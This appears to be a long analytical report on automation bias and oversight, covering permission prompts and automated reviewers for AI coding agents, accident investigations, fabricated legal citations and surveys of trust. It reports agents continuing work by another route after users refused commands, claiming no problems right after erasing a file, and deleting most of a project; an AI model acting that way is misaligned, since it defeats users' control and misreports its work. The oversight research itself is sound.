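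Users objected much more often to plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do, rejecting 39% of them. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That may be so, but a plan also contains more to disagree with. A developer can reject a plan because she prefers a different design, while few developers care how an agent lists a folder's contents. The figure suggests that people engage with plans, but it doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

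The company measured scrutiny directly by hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a specially built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

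Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure, because testers who kept up the early refusal rate would still have approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. They may have found the commands hard to read, or expected no harm in a test environment. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If hasty testers were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the decline is due to differences between testers rather than fatigue.

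Testers added very little to the automated check, refusing only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it let through. If their mistakes had been independent of the software's, they would have refused about 16. The commands the software missed may therefore have been harder for people to catch too, although the numbers are small.

The post reports how many dangerous commands the testers refused but not how many harmless ones, and any comparison of reviewers needs both figures. Without the second, nobody can tell whether the testers were bad at recognising danger or refused almost nothing. The testers also had no project of their own to lose. A developer working on her own code has more reason to look and a better idea of which commands fit the task, but she may also have answered thousands of such prompts before. The company that ran the study also sells the product, which it promotes as a way to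 let agents work for longer without interruption. The difference between 14% and 89% is too large for small flaws to explain, but an independent repetition with developers on their own projects would be more useful than a larger sample.

The company's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, and used a model to grade how much harm each had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

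No person graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, and the post doesn't give the share of manual or automated sessions that were flagged. If the monitoring had flagged 1% of all manual sessions and 3% of all automated ones, the overall rates of serious harm would be about 0.06% and 0.07%, and the automated sessions' advantage would disappear.

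### Less attention, or attention in a different place

Many users remove some or all permission prompts themselves. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

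This could be complacency, as in the gauge-monitoring experiments, or people might be shifting their attention from single commands to the agent's overall progress and stepping in when it goes wrong. That shift could be a better use of their time, since a single command reveals little.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of both close and light supervision. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected an agent while it worked, and 52.3% said they checked the result at the end. But 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring, and 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Respondents could choose several answers, so the same developer may watch one task closely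 and barely monitor the next.

The survey doesn't show which tendency matters more, because it didn't record which agent mistakes people caught. Answering that would require logs showing whether people who turned off the prompts stepped in soon enough when an agent went wrong. Watching an agent's progress works well if it is slowly writing the wrong feature, but if it deletes a folder, the developer may notice only after the folder is gone.

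We also can't rely on self-reports to learn how carefully people read. Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. These answers are hard to reconcile with a 13.6% refusal rate for dangerous commands, although that rate came from different people doing different tasks. People also overstated how much they checked in the Copilot experiment on medical questions.

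The interviews also show why people may check agents less without trusting them more. One developer with three hours to deliver work said, "I'm not going to read anything." In the survey, 62.6% of respondents had doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed. Warning such people about the agent's faults would add little to what they already suspect. They need more time or a quicker way to check the agent's work.

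Even a refusal may not have the effect the user intends. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but continued the work another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that an interface should let people specify whether they are refusing one command or everything that would achieve the same end.

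### Reports of damaged files

Some of the actions people let through do lasting damage. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, in which coding agents misused, or could have misused, their access to files. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm.

The researchers judged that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking permission, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to decide well (a few cases had both problems). Faults in the harness and the model contributed to more cases, 218 and 168 respectively.

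These totals don't show how often agents damage files, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. People are also more likely to post about a wiped drive than a small mistake, and many of the cases involve older models. Prompts might not have prevented the 80 cases in which users had waived them. If those users had approved dangerous commands as readily as the paid testers did, most of the damage would have happened anyway.

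The reports show why relying on the agent's own account is risky. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In one report, an agent said that no problems had occurred right after it erased a file. In 40% of the cases where the outcome was known, users could not fully recover the data or secrets involved.

A permission given to an AI agent for one task can remain in place after the task is done. In one case, a user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that it could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

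### Rules that people write in advance

More specific rules might avoid both the repeated questions and the blanket permissions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and other errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, described in plain language. Eleven were necessary for the tasks. The other seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly that she was travelling, went beyond them.

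The first group approved or refused each of the agent's actions. For the second group, a model reviewed the actions, allowed some and passed the rest to the user. The third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
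|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Out-of-scope actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Out-of-scope actions approved when the user was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the blocking rate among people with their own rules was 20 percentage points lower than among those who approved every action (95% interval 8 to 32) and 14.5 points lower than among those with automated review (3 to 26). Only the larger difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The experiment provides little evidence about how well automated review catches overreach, because the model could not block anything and passed all seven out-of-scope actions to the users to decide.

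The rules protected people poorly, mainly because most of them left the decision to the user. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most out-of-scope actions triggered a prompt, and participants approved two thirds of those. Of the 148 out-of-scope actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

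That doesn't fully explain the result, because people who had to approve every action were also asked each time, and they said yes only 40% of the time. The strictest people in the group with rules may have dropped out of the count of prompts by choosing "never". This could explain part of the difference but not all of it, because 60% of out-of-scope actions in that group still went ahead when the count includes those that rules allowed or blocked automatically. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not ask participants for their reasons.

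Private data is the clearest case of a rule that people could have used but didn't. Nothing in the day's tasks required access to it, so "never" would have blocked every such action without interfering with the work. Yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". That choice was reasonable, because they couldn't know in advance that they would lose nothing by refusing. But before the task, participants had also answered "never" to certain example actions, and when 56 of these came up as prompts during the day, they approved 24. They also felt no less in control than the other groups did.

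Some approvals that count against the users may have been sensible, because people can welcome an action outside the task. Of the people who approved every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many travellers would be glad of the call. The $12 travel insurance is harder to classify. The users also had no real money or privacy at stake. Yan added people to the group with rules after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar among those recruited before then.

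People who judged every action in this study blocked 60% of the out-of-scope ones, more than four times the rate at which the paid testers refused a dangerous command. The actions were described in plain language, and more than a third were out of scope. People who find a questionable request every few minutes keep looking for more, but a developer may approve hundreds of harmless commands before seeing a dangerous one.

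### Better prompts, and fewer of them

The alternatives to asking about every command include asking about the plan, explaining the consequences, making mistakes reversible and letting software do the checking.

Reviewing an agent's plan asks people one question instead of many, at a point when they seem willing to say no. But the agent may depart from the plan. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. If users relax after approving a plan, they may scrutinize a later departure less than they would have if there had been no plan.

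Permission prompts that state an action's consequences address the problem of requests that look acceptable but would violate the user's instructions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both acceptable, but the request doesn't show that the file contains data the user wanted to withhold.

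They tested four prompts on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each. Every volunteer judged six legitimate requests and six that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
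| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence (in the auditor's case, that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows) may have helped further, but the evidence is uncertain. The adjusted difference from the full log was a reduction of 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. All the statements in this experiment were also correct. In a separate test, the software that would have to produce them detected 89.2% of violations, so users would sometimes see a reassuring prompt for a forbidden action.

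Better prompts take longer to read, which matters when unsafe requests are rare. If 1 request in 1,000 were unsafe and these rates held, replacing the short description with the fullest prompt would add about 15 hours of reading and nearly 190 needless refusals for each additional unsafe request caught. That is far too much for routine edits, but it could be worthwhile for the few actions that send data out of the company or spend its money.

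Making actions reversible reduces the harm of a wrong approval, so less depends on the user's vigilance. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent receives a list of the files that changed and can restore the earlier state. They tested it with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which hidden damage came from an ordinary-looking command, such as a formatting tool that also deleted documents. The agent noticed and undid the damage in 8 of them. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code completed about as many with the system as without it, and needed 0.4 user decisions per task instead of 0.9.

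In the other three tasks the agent accepted the damage as a normal result. The changes still awaited the user's approval, but the study involved no real users, so it doesn't show that anyone would have rejected them. If replaced settings look normal to the agent, they may look normal to a hurried developer too. Restoring files also can't undo some actions, such as reading a password or sending an email, so the system still asks for permission before the agent opens sensitive files.

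Automated review removes most of the permission prompts. In the design Anthropic describes, Claude Code takes read-only actions and edits files inside the project without review, and a second model reviews its other actions. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. If the second model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user to decide.

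This reviewer faces the same trade-off as a human one. Its fast first stage wrongly stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions by the company's employees and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. A slower second stage, which rechecks the actions the first stopped, cut the wrongful stops to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate after both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The post predates the tester experiment, and the company has since changed the check.

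In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, doesn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite the work's history. More knowledge of dangerous commands wouldn't solve this, because whether an action is authorised depends on what the user meant. This is a good reason to ask the user about ambiguous cases, provided that there are few enough for her to think about.

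### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that badly designed prompts are only part of the problem, because "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, the person supervising an agent has to pursue her own goal while following the agent's plan, tools and intermediate results, which arrive faster than she can read them, so she falls back on quick judgments. She also gets less practice at the skills she needs to spot the agent's mistakes, because the agent does the work. Bainbridge warned of the same problem for plant operators.

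They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train many models on human feedback, and often judge deployed agents partly by how users respond. A tired user is more likely to approve a confident plan that is easy to skim. If the developer counts that approval as success, training will favour such plans, and the next user will see even fewer signs that a plan needs a closer look. Salerno and colleagues similarly warn that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as proof of what a user wants, since it may reflect fatigue or a deadline. Neither paper shows that the full loop has occurred, but it is plausible, and a developer could test for it by comparing approvals with an independent check of the work.

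Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate pauses and group related actions for review. They want employers to schedule breaks, rotate staff, have people regularly work without AI, and avoid rewarding reviewers for how much they approve. Planted errors would reveal lapses in reviewers' attention. They concede that users may dislike some of these measures, and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance.

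The tester experiment is the hardest evidence for them to answer. Even early in a session, before 50 prompts could have tired anyone, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. To match the automated check, breaks and training would have to raise people's overall catch rate more than sixfold. If people are this bad at judging commands from the start, an organisation gains more by taking the task away from them than by giving them breaks and training.

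That reply is persuasive for clearly dangerous commands, which are the ones the experiment used. It is less persuasive for questions of intent, where the automated check does worse and the user has information that the software lacks. The early testers are also an imperfect baseline, since some may already have formed habits from months of clicking "allow". And one session can't test the argument's longer-term claim, that people lose skill over a year.

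Anthropic still recommends that developers review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Developers who leave everything else to the automated check will have less recent practice judging an agent's proposed actions when they do those reviews.

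## What accident investigations show

An accident investigation works backwards from harm to its causes, using logs, recordings and interviews. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) sort those causes into three levels: the user, including their experience and confidence; the technical design, including the interface and the feedback it gives; and the organisation, which sets the training, procedures and policies.

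The CSET report uses Tesla drivers to illustrate the user level, airliners to illustrate design, and American missile defences to illustrate the organisation. But most accidents have causes at more than one level, and an investigator who settles on one may recommend the wrong remedy.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar. It can label each one as friendly, unknown or hostile based on its position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to a "friend or foe" radio query. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot ranks the threats and a person decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, it fires by itself unless a person stops it.

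During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two coalition aircraft that the system had misclassified, killing three people. One was a British Tornado returning to base. According to the British military inquiry, Patriot classified it as a missile that homes in on radar and received no reply to its friend-or-foe query. The crew saw what looked like an attack on their own position, had about a minute to decide, and fired. The inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

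The human decision therefore gave no protection, because the crew had little to judge by except the output of the system that had made the mistake. Kahn and colleagues write that the Army had also prepared its operators to agree with the system. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, its training relied on rote drills, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given people confidence in the system. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software.

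It is harder to say whether the crew over-relied on the system. If the label had been right, waiting could have killed them. But friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles in that war, so many of the threat labels could be false, as with alarms for rare faults. The Army could more easily have worked that out beforehand than a crew with a minute to act.

### A Tesla on Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. On 23 March 2018, a Model X on Autopilot hit a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs.

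| Time before impact | What the car did | What the driver did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 seconds | Steered left, out of its lane, without an alert | No force on the wheel |
| 3.9 seconds | Stopped detecting a car ahead and sped up from 62 mph towards the set 75 mph | No braking |
| Impact | Hit the barrier at about 71 mph, with no collision warning or automatic braking | No steering or braking |

The car began to steer towards the barrier from about 560 feet away. The NTSB concluded that a game on the driver's phone had probably distracted him. The car had alerted him to hold the wheel three times during the last 19 minutes of the drive, but The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Report Says Tesla Was Accelerating* (2018) notes that all three alerts came more than 15 minutes before the crash.

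A Tesla driver killed in a crash had previously reported that Autopilot steered towards the crash area, and he had corrected it on earlier trips, according to Insurance Journal's *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot Problems* (2020). Kahn and colleagues use Tesla to show how drivers misunderstand a system's abilities, and recommend qualification standards for users. Such standards would probably not have saved this driver, who already knew more about the danger at this spot than a course could have taught him. His corrections had worked each time, which may have made the fault seem manageable.

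The NTSB found that the probable cause was the car's steering together with the driver's distraction and over-reliance, and that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers contributed to the crash. Tesla's system gauged attention by the force on the steering wheel, which a person can apply while looking at a phone. Investigators also found that a crash 11 days earlier had wrecked the cushion in front of the barrier, and that the driver would most likely have survived if the state had repaired it.

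The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Tesla's Autopilot was in use. It set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that investigators could time the approach in 109 of these frontal crashes, and that in 59 of those an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds before impact.

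Drivers had crashed while passing Tesla's attention checks. NHTSA also found that Autopilot switched off its steering when drivers tried to adjust the wheel themselves, while rival systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. Tesla's design could therefore discourage drivers from staying involved in the driving, and NHTSA thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged them to trust the system too much.

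In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles for a software update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks. Kahn and colleagues note that drivers could ignore the accompanying instructions and opt out of some of the safety features. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it opened another into whether the remedy worked (NHTSA, *Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024).

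### Pilots against the software

Unlike the driver in the Tesla crash, the pilots of Lion Air Flight 610 resisted the automation until their Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. The sensor was faulty, so MCAS pushed the nose down when the aircraft wasn't close to a stall.

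The control column shook to warn the pilots of a stall, and their instruments disagreed about speed and height. Nothing on the display identified MCAS, and Boeing had not told them it existed. The captain raised the nose more than 20 times, and each time the software lowered it again. After he handed over the controls, the aircraft dived into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure in March 2019, bringing the total deaths to 346.

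Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct such a failure. According to the NTSB review that Kahn and colleagues cite, pilots on three flights with the fault responded differently from one another and from Boeing's assumptions. On one of them, the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the crash, the crew switched off the motor that was moving the tail and landed safely. But that crew had a third pilot in the cockpit, and a design that needs this much improvisation isn't safe.

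On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice led to inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot switched itself off. The crew then put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover, although a stall warning was sounding. The warning was correct, so the lesson is not that pilots should distrust automation more. Kahn and colleagues blame a combination of human error and an interface that buried the important message among other alerts. They also report a concern that Airbus's protective automation had eroded pilots' flying skills, as Bainbridge had feared for plant operators.

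### A warning silenced after false alarms

The drone operators in Wickens and colleagues' experiment were slower to respond to an alarm that was often false. Organisations sometimes go further and turn the alarm off. The airport radar on Guam had a system that warned controllers when an aircraft was flying too low. The system produced so many false alarms that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran it, suppressed its warnings over almost all of the area it covered.

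In August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 descended too early on its night approach to Guam and hit a hill, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. To reduce nuisance alarms, the FAA had inhibited the radar system at Guam that warns controllers when an aircraft is too low. The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the captain's handling of the approach and the other crew members' failure to monitor it, but it listed the suppressed warnings as a contributing factor. If the system had been working as designed, the controller would have had about a minute to alert the crew.

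This was disuse by an organisation, and neither the controller nor the pilots received a true warning they could have ignored. The FAA had a real problem with false alarms, but it could have reworked the settings that caused them. Instead, it suppressed the alarm almost everywhere, which also removed the protection.

People can also reject correct information without any history of false alarms. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, while the crew reported a descending military aircraft. The Navy trained its crews to rely on their own judgment more than the Army trained Patriot crews to, but this crew was also fighting Iranian vessels and expected an attack.

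### Invented citations in court

Lawyers who use language models have far more time to check the output than a missile crew does. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, a lawyer with limited access to a legal database used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim. ChatGPT supplied at least six court decisions that did not exist, with quotations. A second lawyer signed the filing without reading any of the cases, according to Legal Dive. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the decisions, the two lawyers submitted supposed copies that ChatGPT had also written.

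The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they stood by the false cases instead of correcting the record. The *Mata v. Avianca* opinion finds nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but holds that lawyers have a "gatekeeping role" to ensure their filings are accurate.

The same mistake persisted in 2026, despite newer models and plenty of warnings. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer who wrote a brief with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. A law clerk caught invented quotations in the draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it, and the judge then found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented. The lawyer had treated the clerk's findings as errors to fix rather than as evidence that the rest of the brief needed checking.

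In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), quoted in Expert Witness, England's High Court told lawyers that those who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. Asking the chatbot again would not meet that standard.

The researcher Damien Charlotin maintains the best-known count of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. He includes a decision when a court has found or implied that a party relied on material invented by AI. An opponent's allegation isn't enough, although he makes some exceptions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Courts can't always establish the cause. New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* reports that, in an earlier ruling in the Ayinde case, the judge could not determine whether AI had produced the five fictitious citations.

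*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database of these hallucinations held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The quarterly number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and doesn't consider the total large.

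The count is a minimum. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many false citations go unnoticed, that courts often don't mention the ones they spot, and that most state trial court decisions never reach the databases that researchers search. The recent fall could also have more than one cause. An analysis by the company LawDistrict, described in Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026), found that 53% of the errors cited non-existent cases and 26% misdescribed real ones. A search exposes an invented case in seconds, but someone has to read a real case to find out that it was misdescribed. If newer models invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, the number of detected errors could fall faster than the total number of errors.

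### What investigations miss

Accident investigation records describe causes that an experiment would be unlikely to include. No laboratory study of drivers would have covered the state's failure to repair a crash cushion, and a study of individual controllers would have missed the FAA's decision to suppress a warning system. Investigators can also trace a failure through years of training and procurement, as the reviewers of the Patriot incidents did.

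Investigators study failures and rarely know how often the same people and machines succeeded. Charlotin's database doesn't show how many lawyers used AI and checked its citations. NHTSA could not calculate a reliable crash rate for Autopilot because Tesla mostly receives data on crashes in which an airbag or similar device deploys. Airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes reported to police. NHTSA's review supports the claim that many drivers were not paying attention before they crashed, but it can't establish whether Autopilot causes more crashes than it prevents.

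The same gap makes it hard to identify causes. Suppose drivers had their hands off the wheel before 9 of 10 fatal crashes on Autopilot. If drivers also have their hands off the wheel during 90% of all driving on Autopilot, the crashes give no evidence that hands-off driving is dangerous. Investigators would need records of ordinary trips to make that comparison.

Hindsight can also bias investigators. Once they know that an aircraft was friendly or that a car was heading for a barrier, the clues that pointed that way stand out. The Patriot crew had to interpret the same signals without knowing the answer. NHTSA partly avoided this problem by measuring how long each hazard was in view, but "visible to an attentive driver" is still a judgment made by someone who knows where to look. Investigators could test such judgments by mixing the recordings with others from uneventful trips and showing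 them to people who don't know the outcomes.

### The moral crumple zone

Hindsight can also make the person at the controls look more blameworthy than they were. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which crushes in a collision to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame even if they had little control over what happened, and that this protects the technology and its makers.

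Tesla's record only partly supports this. The Mountain View driver had almost six seconds to brake, so he had some control. But Tesla had sold a system that let his attention lapse and did not warn him when it left the lane. NHTSA's *PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary* covers 16 crashes at emergency and roadwork scenes, in which Autopilot gave up control on average less than a second before impact. A driver who takes over at that point is formally in charge but can do almost nothing. In the crashes with video, however, the scene had been visible for an average of eight seconds.

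The NTSB cited Tesla's design as well as the driver's distraction, and NHTSA's investigation led to the recall. A Florida jury also held Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot bent down to look for his phone, ran a stop sign and killed a 22-year-old woman. 凤凰网 (Ifeng), a Chinese news site, reported in July 2026 that the jury had assigned Tesla 33% of the fault and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

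In its appeal, Tesla's lawyers argued in November 2026 that the driver's recklessness caused the crash and that the car had no defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side replies that the jury heard enough evidence that Autopilot's defects contributed to the crash and that the driver had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). If Tesla wins outright, the driver will be left with the blame, as Elish's argument predicts. But the jury's division of fault was not obviously unfair to the driver, who had taken his eyes off the road.

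Reaching that verdict also took more than six years, extensive data and a lawsuit. Few crashes get such scrutiny, and in an ordinary insurance claim the driver may well be the only person blamed. Elish's argument could therefore hold for many minor accidents even though it fits the famous ones poorly.

It fits the lawyers in *Mata* least well, because they had time to check and a professional duty to do so. But *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. These people can use free tools to find out whether a case exists, but without legal training they may be unable to tell whether a real case supports their argument.

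## Surveys and long-term studies of trust, checking and skill

Accident investigations reveal little about the many people who use AI without having an accident. Surveys can include them, but record only what respondents say about themselves.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The survey covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Australia Lags in Trust of AI Despite Growing Use*. About 66% said they intentionally used AI regularly for personal purposes, work or study, but only 46% were willing to trust AI systems.

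If 66% of people use AI regularly and 54% are not willing to trust it, at least 20% must be in both groups. This need not be inconsistent, because someone may distrust "AI systems" in general but have good reason to trust the one that translates her emails. Lee and See described this problem of specificity.

The New Times also reports from the survey that 66% of people relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy (coincidentally the same as the figure for regular use) and that 56% made mistakes in their work because of AI. The 66% is a share of people, so it doesn't show how often they skipped a check or how much was at stake. The 56% can include only people who learned of their mistakes. Both figures reflect the use of AI systems from 2024 and very early 2025.

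### What developers say about trust and checking

Software developers use AI more heavily than most people and can often test its output. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received 30,903 valid responses to its 2026 survey between 23 June and 5 August, according to Libnanews' *Developers*. Of the 17,464 people who answered the question about use, 65.9% used coding assistants or agents. Almost half of respondents said they trusted AI when they could easily verify its work, but only 6.6% would trust it for important decisions. Entrepreneur's *Here's What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026) reports that 31% of daily users spent at least four hours a day with the tools.

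Using a tool for hours without trusting it with important decisions can be sensible, as long as people check the rest of its output. Stack Overflow recruited the volunteer respondents mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list, so they may not represent developers in general.

It is hard to tell whether developers' trust in AI is rising or falling. In 2025, 46% said they didn't trust the accuracy of AI output, up from 31% the year before, according to ITPro's *84% of software developers are now using AI*. The 2026 figures can't be compared with these because they cover the conditions under which developers trust AI. The question about use changed too. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) gives the earlier wording as "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" The 2026 version covered AI tools or agents used "in your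 role at work", and respondents ticked the kinds they used.

A survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking software, covered more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work in the past year. According to @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always verified it before committing it (saving it to the project's record). At least 48% of the developers therefore had some doubt about the code but did not always check it.

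The headline of ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* says that nearly half of developers don't check AI code. This overstates the result, because someone who checks nine changes out of ten couldn't answer that they "always" check. The 96% figure for developers who don't fully trust AI code is also weak evidence of distrust, since a careful programmer wouldn't fully trust any code, including her own. More usefully, 38% said AI code takes more effort to review than a colleague's, which gives them a reason to skip checks, as in the cost-of-checking model.

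JetBrains, which makes programming software, found that developers had become much more willing to delegate to AI. @IT's *AIエージェントを使いこなす開発者ほど「人間は不要になる」* reports that the share ready to leave writing application code to AI rose from 18% in spring 2025 to 50% in mid-2026. The share ready to leave code review entirely to AI rose from 33% to 43%. Some of this increase may be justified, because coding agents improved over the same period.

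In JetBrains' 2026 report, 58% of developers said they had to spend more time reviewing AI output, according to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*. This doesn't necessarily mean they review it more carefully. If a team produces twice as much code and spends 50% more time on review, it spends a quarter less time on each line.

### Confidence and critical thinking

Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about their critical thinking when using generative AI. Workers with more confidence in the AI tended to report less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves tended to report more. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites the survey as evidence that knowledge workers report less mental effort when using these tools.

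One explanation is that checking takes time. The office worker with the customer records expects a 2-minute check to save more time than it takes if she believes that 5% of the records are wrong and that she would catch 80% of the errors. If she gains confidence in the AI and thinks only 2% are wrong, or loses confidence in herself and expects to catch only 30% of errors, she expects the check to save less than a minute and has a reason to stop checking.

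But the survey cannot show that confidence changes how people think. An easy task could both make a worker confident in the AI and require little thought. Or people who examine AI output closely could find more errors and lose confidence in it. People also report their checking inaccurately, as the participants who used Copilot for medical questions did. Shen and Tamkin caution that surveys of this kind may not capture the effects of using AI. Thinking less about a reliable tool's output may also be a good use of a worker's time.

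### Colonoscopies before and after AI

A person who decides to check AI output also needs the skill to find its errors. During a colonoscopy, doctors look through a camera for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Higher adenoma detection rates are associated with fewer later cancers and deaths, so a loss of this skill could harm patients.

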